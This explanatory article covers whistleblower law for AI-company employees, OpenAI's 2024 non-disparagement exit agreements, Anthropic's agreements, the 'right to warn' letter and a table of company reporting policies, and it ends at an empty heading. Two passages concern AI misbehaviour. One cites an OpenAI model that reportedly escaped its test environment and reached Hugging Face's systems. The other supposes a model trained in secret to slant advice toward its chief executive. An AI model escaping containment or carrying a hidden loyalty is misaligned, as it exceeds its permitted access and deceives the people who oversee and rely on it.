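# Whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies

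## What is a whistleblower at an AI company, and what does ordinary US law protect?

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish that person. In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, the subject mainly concerns people who work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, points out that most of what the public learns about developers' practices is what the developers choose to disclose. Employees are one of the few other sources.

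Whistleblowing at AI companies drew wide attention in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about the technology. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the employees complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California has since enacted AI-specific protections in SB 53, and senators have proposed a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Most of the employment law that applies to AI staff is older than both measures, which are meant to address its limits.

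### Reports, channels and retaliation

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Bommasani and colleagues note that protection tends to depend on whether the report concerns an appropriate subject and whether the employee follows the established procedure for making it. Reports can go through internal channels, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, or through external channels, such as a regulator, Congress, an outside evaluator or the press.

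Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for making a report, and it can be hard to recognise from outside. The Office of Special Counsel handles such complaints from federal staff. Its guide *Whistleblower Retaliation* gives the example of a supervisor who orders an employee's transfer to another location because the employee reported safety violations to senior officials.

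Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material, often to a journalist and often anonymously. A leaker may have the same motives as a whistleblower, and newspapers tend to use one word for both, but the difference matters in law because none of the older statutes that protect private-sector staff lists the press as a recipient. An employee who resigns in protest gives up the job that anti-retaliation law exists to protect, and unless she also explains what she saw, nobody learns anything specific from her departure. Open internal dissent, such as arguing in a meeting that a release is premature, is a normal part of work and becomes a protected disclosure only if the employee reports facts that a statute covers.

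Two kinds of discovery matter most here, and the first is a hidden safety failure. Suppose an engineer tests a model due for release next week and finds that, in about one attempt in twenty, it gives working instructions for disabling a city's water-treatment controls. Her company's internal safety policy requires a fix before release, but her manager marks the finding as low priority and keeps the release date.

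The other is a power grab, in which one person or a small group uses AI to gain control over a company or a state by illegitimate means. Suppose an engineer who maintains training records notices that a training run is missing from the log the board sees. The data in that run train the model to slant its advice to government clients in the chief executive's favour. This kind of concealed disposition is called a hidden loyalty.

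### Why speaking is expensive

Employment in nearly every American state is "at will", meaning that either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a law provides otherwise. Anti-retaliation statutes are exceptions to that rule, and an employee whose report falls outside every exception usually has no claim, even if her manager admits firing her for it. Courts in many states, including California, also allow suits over dismissals that violate public policy, but the employee normally has to point to an existing legal provision that expresses that policy.

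AI employees who disclose confidential information also risk a lawsuit, because they typically sign non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law applies on top of the contract. At a frontier developer, much of what might be worth reporting, such as an evaluation result or a security weakness, is arguably a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Sonia Katyal, treats this secrecy as a central obstacle to holding the makers of algorithms to account. She describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, as one of the first, and one of the few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements.

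Dismissal can also cost an employee equity. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over several years, and a dismissed employee ordinarily loses whatever has not vested. If the company is privately held, she may also need its cooperation to turn the vested part into cash. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

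Many employers outside AI use all of these arrangements, but frontier developers are unusual in the size of the equity and the share of the work that counts as secret. Any benefit from the engineer's report in the water-treatment example goes to strangers, while a manager can dismiss her the same afternoon, the company can sue her over the test results she showed to someone, and she may lose more in unvested shares than she earns in several years of salary.

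### The laws that predate AI

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employees. Congress has legislated sector by sector, often after a scandal. *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (Stophel, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, sets out the separate federal provisions. Four of them, along with one section of California's Labor Code, matter most to someone at an AI company.

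The whistleblower law that covers the widest range of subjects protects federal employees, not employees of AI companies. The *Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989* strengthened rules that Congress first enacted in 1978. The current rules, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, forbid officials to punish a federal employee or job applicant for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement, gross waste of public money, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The main clause covers "any disclosure", whoever receives it, except of information that a law specifically prohibits her from disclosing or that an executive order requires her to keep secret for national defence or foreign affairs. Congress also barred agencies from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement that lacks a set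 statement preserving whistleblower rights. The rules do not cover the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies.

Public-sector whistleblower protections don't directly cover employees of private AI developers. Bommasani and colleagues say these protections may in some cases reach private employees when the government buys AI from their company.

Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after Enron collapsed, does cover the private sector. Its whistleblower section, which the Labor Department reproduces from the U.S. Code as *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It protects employees who report mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or other fraud against shareholders. They can report to a supervisor, a federal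 agency or Congress. An employee who wins gets her job back with back pay, interest and legal costs, but she has only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department. No employment contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The act covers Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, because it is a listed company, but not a developer with no registered securities and no duty to file reports.

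The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the 2008 financial crisis, has more generous terms and no such limit on which employers it covers. An employee can go straight to federal court and recover double back pay. If her information leads to sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay her between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Because of that definition, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank did not protect Somers, who had reported suspected violations to senior management but never to the SEC (Vanatko, 2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*).

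Data before the Court showed that about 80 percent of the people who received SEC awards in 2016 had first reported inside their company. If an employee of a privately held developer does the same, neither act protects her between her internal report and her report to the SEC.

California law matters more than any other state's because so many AI companies have their headquarters there. *Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) covers every industry. It forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something violates a statute, rule or regulation and reports it to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with power to investigate. It also protects an employee whose employer suspects that she has reported or is about to, and it bars a new employer from punishing her for a report she made in an earlier job. The penalty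 is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, on top of other remedies.

Under the next section of the California Code, 1102.6, once the employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the punishment, the employer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. This helps a good deal in cases like an unexplained dismissal, where the employee can rarely prove what her manager was thinking.

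The weak point for AI staff is subdivision (g), which exempts an employer's action against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets. A California regulator's guide, *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*, states without qualification that state law does not protect disclosures by private-sector employees that reveal a trade secret.

A federal provision fills part of that gap. Under a 2016 amendment to trade-secret law, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), people are not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements, but the only penalty for leaving it out is that they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee concerned.

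A court first granted the immunity in 2018, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*. A dismissed manager had sued her former employer, which countersued her for giving trade secrets to her attorney, and the judge found that the immunity covered her disclosure. The immunity protects against trade-secret claims but not against dismissal. So a Californian who confidentially sends an agency a secret document showing a crime is safe from a trade-secret suit, but under the text of subdivision (g) she may still lose the state's protection for her job.

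### Illegal, or only dangerous

Apart from the rules for federal employees, these laws use an illegality standard, which protects a report only if it concerns a suspected breach of law. Bommasani and colleagues cite a survey of protections across several jurisdictions that found the same focus. As an example of what this standard misses, they describe an AI company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which is a clear risk but may not violate any law. A danger standard instead protects a report of a "substantial and specific danger" even if no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues write that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception.

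In the water-treatment example, the engineer tells the company's head of safety, then writes to a state agency, and the company dismisses her. Both recipients are on California's list. A court would next look for a statute or rule that she had reasonable cause to think the company was violating. Before legislatures took up AI safety, there was probably none on these facts. The company broke its own policy, but no statute specifically forbade releasing a model with a known dangerous flaw. A reasonable but mistaken belief would still count, but it would have to be about a violation of some legal rule. Her case would therefore fail before the burden-shifting rule applied. The trade-secret immunity would not protect her either, for the same reason, so the company could also sue her over the test results she attached to her letter.

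A good lawyer would look for another legal basis for protection. If the company had assured investors that it fixes such flaws before release, she could report the false assurance to the SEC as a securities matter. If it had told customers the same, she might allege deceptive advertising. Her protection would then depend on what the company had promised and to whom, and would have little to do with the danger to the water supply.

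Suppose that a federal agency had built the model, employed the engineer and decided on the release. The test in the federal act is whether a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the engineer knew or could readily find out, could reasonably conclude that the government's actions are evidence of such a danger. A reproducible result with a stated target and failure rate looks specific, and the loss of a city's water treatment looks substantial. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe. The engineer would very likely be protected even if she cited no law. A colleague who wrote that AI in general was moving too fast would likely not be protected. Neither would one who objected only to the timing of the release, because the act excludes disagreements over lawful policy decisions unless they reveal one of the listed wrongs.

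Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned a government body. That warning would have been far more useful than a report made after the break-in, but it would have had a weaker legal basis, because an employee reporting afterward could at least point to computer crime laws.

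The case for the illegality standard is that employers can know in advance what it covers, and legislators decide which risks are unacceptable. Business groups also worry about cost. In the *Digital Realty* case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued, in Vanatko's account, that a wider definition of whistleblower would bring more expensive suits. The illegality standard also covers more dangers as legislators impose new duties on AI developers, because some dangerous conduct then becomes illegal. But it works badly before legislators act, and they had not yet acted for most of frontier AI's short history.

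Neither standard fits the power grab well. If the engineer who found the hidden training run can show fraud on investors or on the government client, the illegality standard may protect her. California's official workplace notice, which Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice* reproduces, also directs reports of breached fiduciary duty (a company's legal duty of loyalty to its shareholders, investors or employees) to the state Attorney General's hotline. A danger standard limited to public health and safety fits a secretly loyal model poorly, because such a model need not put anyone in physical danger. The federal act lists "abuse of authority" as a separate ground, but only for government conduct.

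## How did OpenAI's exit agreements keep former employees silent?

The statutes described so far mostly limit what an employer can do to its current employees. People leaving OpenAI no longer had jobs there to lose, but the exit paperwork put at risk equity they had already earned and required them to keep its terms secret.

### What leavers had to sign

Kelsey Piper (2024) first described the agreements in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published on the news site Vox on 17 May 2024. Five days later, a second Vox report drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents to explain how the process worked.

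OpenAI, a private company then valued at about $80 billion, paid its staff largely in equity units. Under the rules of the holding company that handled those units, former employees who did not sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving would lose even their vested units. The paperwork for new employees mentioned this condition, but few people gave it much thought because a general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past grievances.

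The release that OpenAI presented to departing employees went much further. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the main clauses. Employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. This promise had no end date and could cover true statements based entirely on public information. They also promised to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who broke either promise became liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, without limit.

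Another clause barred departing employees from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others. The post's writers read it as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances, which for someone working in AI policy could include supporting a regulation. Jacob Hilton replied that it was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships, and the writers conceded that he might be right. The wording they quote fits his reading better.

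OpenAI let leavers keep their vested units in return for signing. Contract law generally requires each side to give something of value, and courts are often sceptical when one side offers only what it already owed. OpenAI could have argued that its rules had made the units conditional from the start. One signer commented on the LessWrong post that, according to legal advice they received later, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Few leavers could have found this out in the time they had. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

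One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents, threatening instead to exclude him from future tender offers. In a tender offer, a private company arranges for current and former staff to sell their shares to investors, and this was the usual way to turn OpenAI units into cash. Someone excluded from every tender offer still owns her units but may not be able to sell them for years, if ever. The holding company's rules gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part and allowed it to reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero.

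### Why an unused threat worked

OpenAI maintains that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a departing employee with a week to decide could judge the risk only from the documents and the company's emails. If she held $2 million in vested units and thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI would cancel them if she didn't sign, her expected loss from refusing would be $100,000. She would gain only the freedom to make criticisms she might never want to make. Many sensible people would sign in that position, and according to Vox, most departing employees did.

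After signing, she faced a similar calculation whenever she considered writing something critical, except that the possible loss was now unlimited. Selling her units didn't end the risk, because the liability lasted for life. The agreement could deter criticism without OpenAI suing anyone. A lawsuit might even have weakened the threat, since a court could have thrown the agreement out and everyone else would have learned of it from the publicity.

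The secrecy clause made the ban on criticism more effective. It prevented former colleagues from discussing the agreements with each other, and current employees often did not learn what they would have to sign until they resigned. It also misled outsiders. When Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team with him, resigned in May 2024, people speculated about a secret project or a purge, and almost no former employees offered an explanation. Leike at first said only that he had resigned, then published his criticisms a few days later. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed since 2017, and outsiders could easily have taken their silence as a sign that they had few complaints.

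It is harder to say how much criticism the agreements prevented. The signer who doubted the agreement was enforceable, and had since sold the equity, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed, and thought other pressures mattered more. One was the ordinary confidentiality agreement, which already covered anything learned inside the company. Another was the informal power of AI companies, which can refuse to collaborate with a critic or make life difficult for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be seen as neutral experts. This is one person's recollection, but the point about confidentiality applies to everyone. Releasing employees from the ban on criticism doesn't permit them to reveal a safety failure they learned of at work.

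### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known person to have refused to sign. He left OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that the equity at stake was worth nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, but said it was hard to value.

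Accounts differ on whether Kokotajlo lost his equity. Piper's article, published while OpenAI's threat still stood, says that he had to surrender it. Six days later, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the former employee had signed. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo kept his units, but he could not have known this when he refused to sign, so he still took the risk of losing them. Even after refusing, he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

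### How OpenAI reversed itself

OpenAI first responded to Piper's article by stating that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources inside the company considered this a policy change. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, the day after the article appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed on social media that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that also leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

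The second Vox report, on 22 May, made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter that told departing employees to sign the release within 60 days or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disparagement agreement. In April 2023, Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained clauses on cancelling units and restricting sales. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

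Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature doesn't prove this, because chief executives sign long legal documents drafted by their lawyers and may not read every clause. But it does show that he approved the terms a year before he said he had not known about them. In April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, a group of former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

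On 23 May OpenAI told former employees, in a message that CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles reported, that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the non-solicitation terms (which restrict recruiting former colleagues), and would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork.

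### Who was still bound

When OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses, it made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Former staff who discussed the exception online thought it applied to some of the most senior leavers, who are likely to know the most about decisions at the top. Some former staff with ordinary agreements were also unsure of their position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees but did not explain who was left out.

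The wording of the messages varied too. OpenAI told some recipients that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement". It told others that it was releasing them only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, which left the secrecy clause in place. One former employee who received the narrower version concluded that he could not announce his release, because that would reveal the agreement, and he stayed quiet until human resources gave him permission. The signer who had taken legal advice noted that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so the legal effect of an email from the company was unclear.

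When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release, out of the 500 or more who might have signed. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI had not contacted everyone. It expressed particular concern about former employees who had joined government AI safety institutes and organisations that evaluate AI models, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest. It asked anyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the remaining silences more informative.

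The figure of five probably understates how many former employees OpenAI released. Some people were unsure whether they could mention their release, and others did not want to discuss a former employer in public. One participant in the discussion had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees who had signed, and all of them said OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual agreements, this participant knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received the message. Most ordinary signers were therefore probably free of the ban on criticism by the summer of 2024, although no outsider could check each case.

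In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon replied that it would not, again with an exception for mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote on 1 August that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

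OpenAI was less definite about the threat over tender offers. Vox asked whether the company would exclude people from sales for refusing to sign. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. Because the reply was about where people work, it left the question open.

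### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The reversal in May concerned what former employees could say in public. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts also interfered with reports to the government. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July, and The Washington Post made the letter public in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

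Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
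- The confidentiality terms covered the agreements themselves, which hid the alleged violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade-secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities.

Complaints of this kind rest on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids any action to impede someone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule in effect applies to "any person", so private companies such as OpenAI are not exempt. It also doesn't require proof that a clause silenced anybody. When the SEC first used the rule, against the engineering contractor KBR in 2015, it imposed a penalty even though it knew of no employee whom the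 clause had stopped from reporting. OpenAI's argument that it had never acted on its threats would therefore have been a weak defence.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell past and current employees of their right to report. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In the statement the Post printed, she did not address the alleged consent requirement or the waiver of awards. An internal policy that allows reporting is also little help to employees whose contracts appear to forbid it.

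Kohn said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) requested the revised agreements, a list of SEC investigations of the company since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities. His staff had asked for records twice in July and received none, according to Post coverage reprinted in the Portland Press Herald (2024). OpenAI told the newspaper that it had updated its documents.

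Other companies also used restrictive confidentiality terms. In December 2023 the lawyer Chris Baker won a $27 million settlement for Google employees, who claimed that Google's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing and other protected activity. Baker told the Post that employers were willing to take the legal risk because they had learned that leaks sometimes cost far more than lawsuits.

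### Anthropic's agreements

In mid-2024 a LessWrong writer known as Habryka claimed that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had also asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He cited private information and did not say how many people were involved.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months, then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement when he left in 2022. Both sides agreed not to disparage each other and to keep the agreement's existence confidential, and Anthropic paid him in cash in return. He had no equity, and the company did not threaten anything he had already earned. It also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, and the agreement expressly allowed him to make protected disclosures under British employment law and to report crimes or regulatory breaches. Even so, he wrote that he had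 undervalued his ability to speak freely.

One of Anthropic's co-founders replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such an agreement could now say so, he wrote, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. Nanda asked to be released from both the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, and the company agreed.

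Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's in the way that matters most to departing employees. They could turn down the payment and be no worse off, whereas those who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing what they had earned. For outsiders the effect was much the same, because they could not tell who had accepted money to keep quiet. Anthropic's promise also fell short of a full release. One reader asked whether the company would still enforce old agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. The co-founder did say that Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under mutual agreements.

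### Exit terms in 2026

The old OpenAI contracts became public because former employees leaked them. Outsiders depend mainly on the companies' own descriptions of the terms that replaced them. Two departures in 2026 show how equity can still affect what departing employees say, even without a clause about criticism.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their equity vested. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up equity that had not yet vested. He presented the loss as a reason to believe him, since he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

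When Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, spoke to Fortune (2026) in July, his OpenAI equity had vested but he could not yet sell it. He described it as a "huge proportion of my net worth" and a source of stress. If OpenAI has kept its promises, someone in his position can criticise the company without breaking an exit agreement, but criticism that damaged the company would still reduce the value of their equity.

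## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and what have companies granted?

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked every frontier developer for wider promises than OpenAI had made less than two weeks earlier, when it told former employees that it would not enforce its exit terms. The letter was published on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company who gave his name. Three prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

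The signatories argued that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious various risks are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The companies also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change that. OpenAI had announced one such structure a week earlier, a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories concluded that until governments oversaw the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account.

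The letter gives no example of a hidden danger, possibly because of the signatories' confidentiality agreements, so readers had to judge the argument without a case to test it on. *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, describes the letter as part of a pattern already familiar from Meta and Google. A company sets up a safety team and gradually stops funding it, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

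### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to the following:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by hindering any vested economic benefit.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
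3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns with the public or any of those three bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. If other processes have failed, it will not punish current or former employees for making confidential information about risks public.

The promise about criticism closely matches what OpenAI had threatened. A company would break it by excluding a critic from tender offers, because exclusion hinders a vested benefit even if the critic still owns the units. The promise does not mention unvested equity or dismissal, so on those points a current employee would have to rely on the separate promise to support open criticism.

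The signatories did not define "verifiably anonymous". It presumably means that an employee can check for herself that nobody can trace her report. The process also has to reach all three recipients, so a hotline that reaches only the company's own staff would not be enough.

The promise about going public depends on whether the company has an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If it does, employees should use that process first, and the promise protects them in publishing confidential information only if the process fails. If the company has no such process, they remain free to go straight to the public. Either way, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could therefore keep most concerns from becoming public by building a good process.

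The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long an employee must wait before concluding that it has failed. In the water-treatment example, the release is a week away, so if the engineer waits a month for an answer, the public will already be using the model.

### Trade secrets, security and existing hotlines

Companies' main objection to whistleblower protections has been that staff would reveal trade secrets. The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had used this argument to lobby against laws containing such protections, though Anthropic openly supported California's SB 53. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to whistleblowers, accepts that executives are right to fear giving staff "carte blanche" to release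 trade secrets.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined trade secrets and intellectual property as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them. He defined confidential information as anything non-public, including internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give no competitive advantage. On these definitions, the engineer's finding that the model gives dangerous instructions in one attempt in twenty is confidential but is not a trade secret, because no rival could build the model from it. The method used to train the model would be a trade secret.

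A company's lawyers don't have to accept Saunders's definitions, and could argue that evaluation results are trade secrets too. The letter is also less careful than Saunders was, because it explicitly exempts trade secrets in its principle on open criticism but not in its principle on going public.

Security is a more difficult objection, because news that a safeguard fails may tell attackers where to look even if it is useless to a competitor. If the engineer starts with a regulator, the regulator can act on the details without publishing them. If she has no adequate process and goes to a journalist, she can report the failure rate and withhold the prompts that cause the failures. But even knowing that a weakness exists helps attackers a little, and the letter gives no rule for weighing that against the public's interest in knowing.

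Companies could also point to their existing hotlines, such as the anonymous, round-the-clock Integrity Line that OpenAI introduced in April 2024, according to its web page on the *Raising Concerns Policy*. But a hotline managed by the company requires employees to trust the company to deal with a concern by itself, which the signatories wanted to avoid.

### What the companies have published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal reporting policy. On AI safety, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. In January 2026, the company replaced it with a 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which also covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no law or policy has been violated.

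Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders. Anthropic had not published the policies under which it handles other misconduct. In its *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, Anthropic also lists an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for Responsible Scaling Policy breaches as anonymous.

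Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies. Most of what outsiders know about their policies comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and surveys AI companies. Its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) adds information about Meta. The table combines these sources with the two published policies. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI rest largely on what those two companies said about themselves in late 2025.

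| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its scaling policy | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | No policy |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors, other service providers; more groups in the EU | Employees and board members; apparently research partners | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers, research partners | "Covered individuals"; full terms not public | Not stated |
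| On what | Breaches of law or policy; good-faith AI safety concerns | Breaches of the scaling policy | Breaches of law or safety framework; other safety concerns; misleading outsiders | Breaches of the code; AI rules in preparation | Breaches of law |
| To whom | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, hotline; outside authorities | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, ethics officer, Compliance, Legal, HR, outside party; authorities | Hotline; planned AI reports go to governance staff and the Chief AI Officer | Manager, Legal, HR; authorities |
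| Anonymously? | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, through an outside provider's tool | Yes | Yes, under the planned AI rules | Yes, but no stated technical safeguards |
| Who investigates | Compliance, HR or security teams; Compliance reviews safety concerns with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | A reporting function under the board, Compliance/Legal and HR | Not public | A reporting function under Compliance/Legal |
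| If leaders or lawyers are the subject | Check for conflicts of interest; no separate route | Reports about the officer go to the president | Function can investigate senior management without approval | No separate route found | Function can investigate senior management without approval |

Microsoft is not among the nine companies in the index. The Future of Life Institute cites it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is open about its whistleblowing system, and says such companies publish yearly statistics on reports. But these are general corporate systems, and the index does not show how Microsoft would treat a concern about an AI model when no rule has been broken.

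### How the policies work in practice

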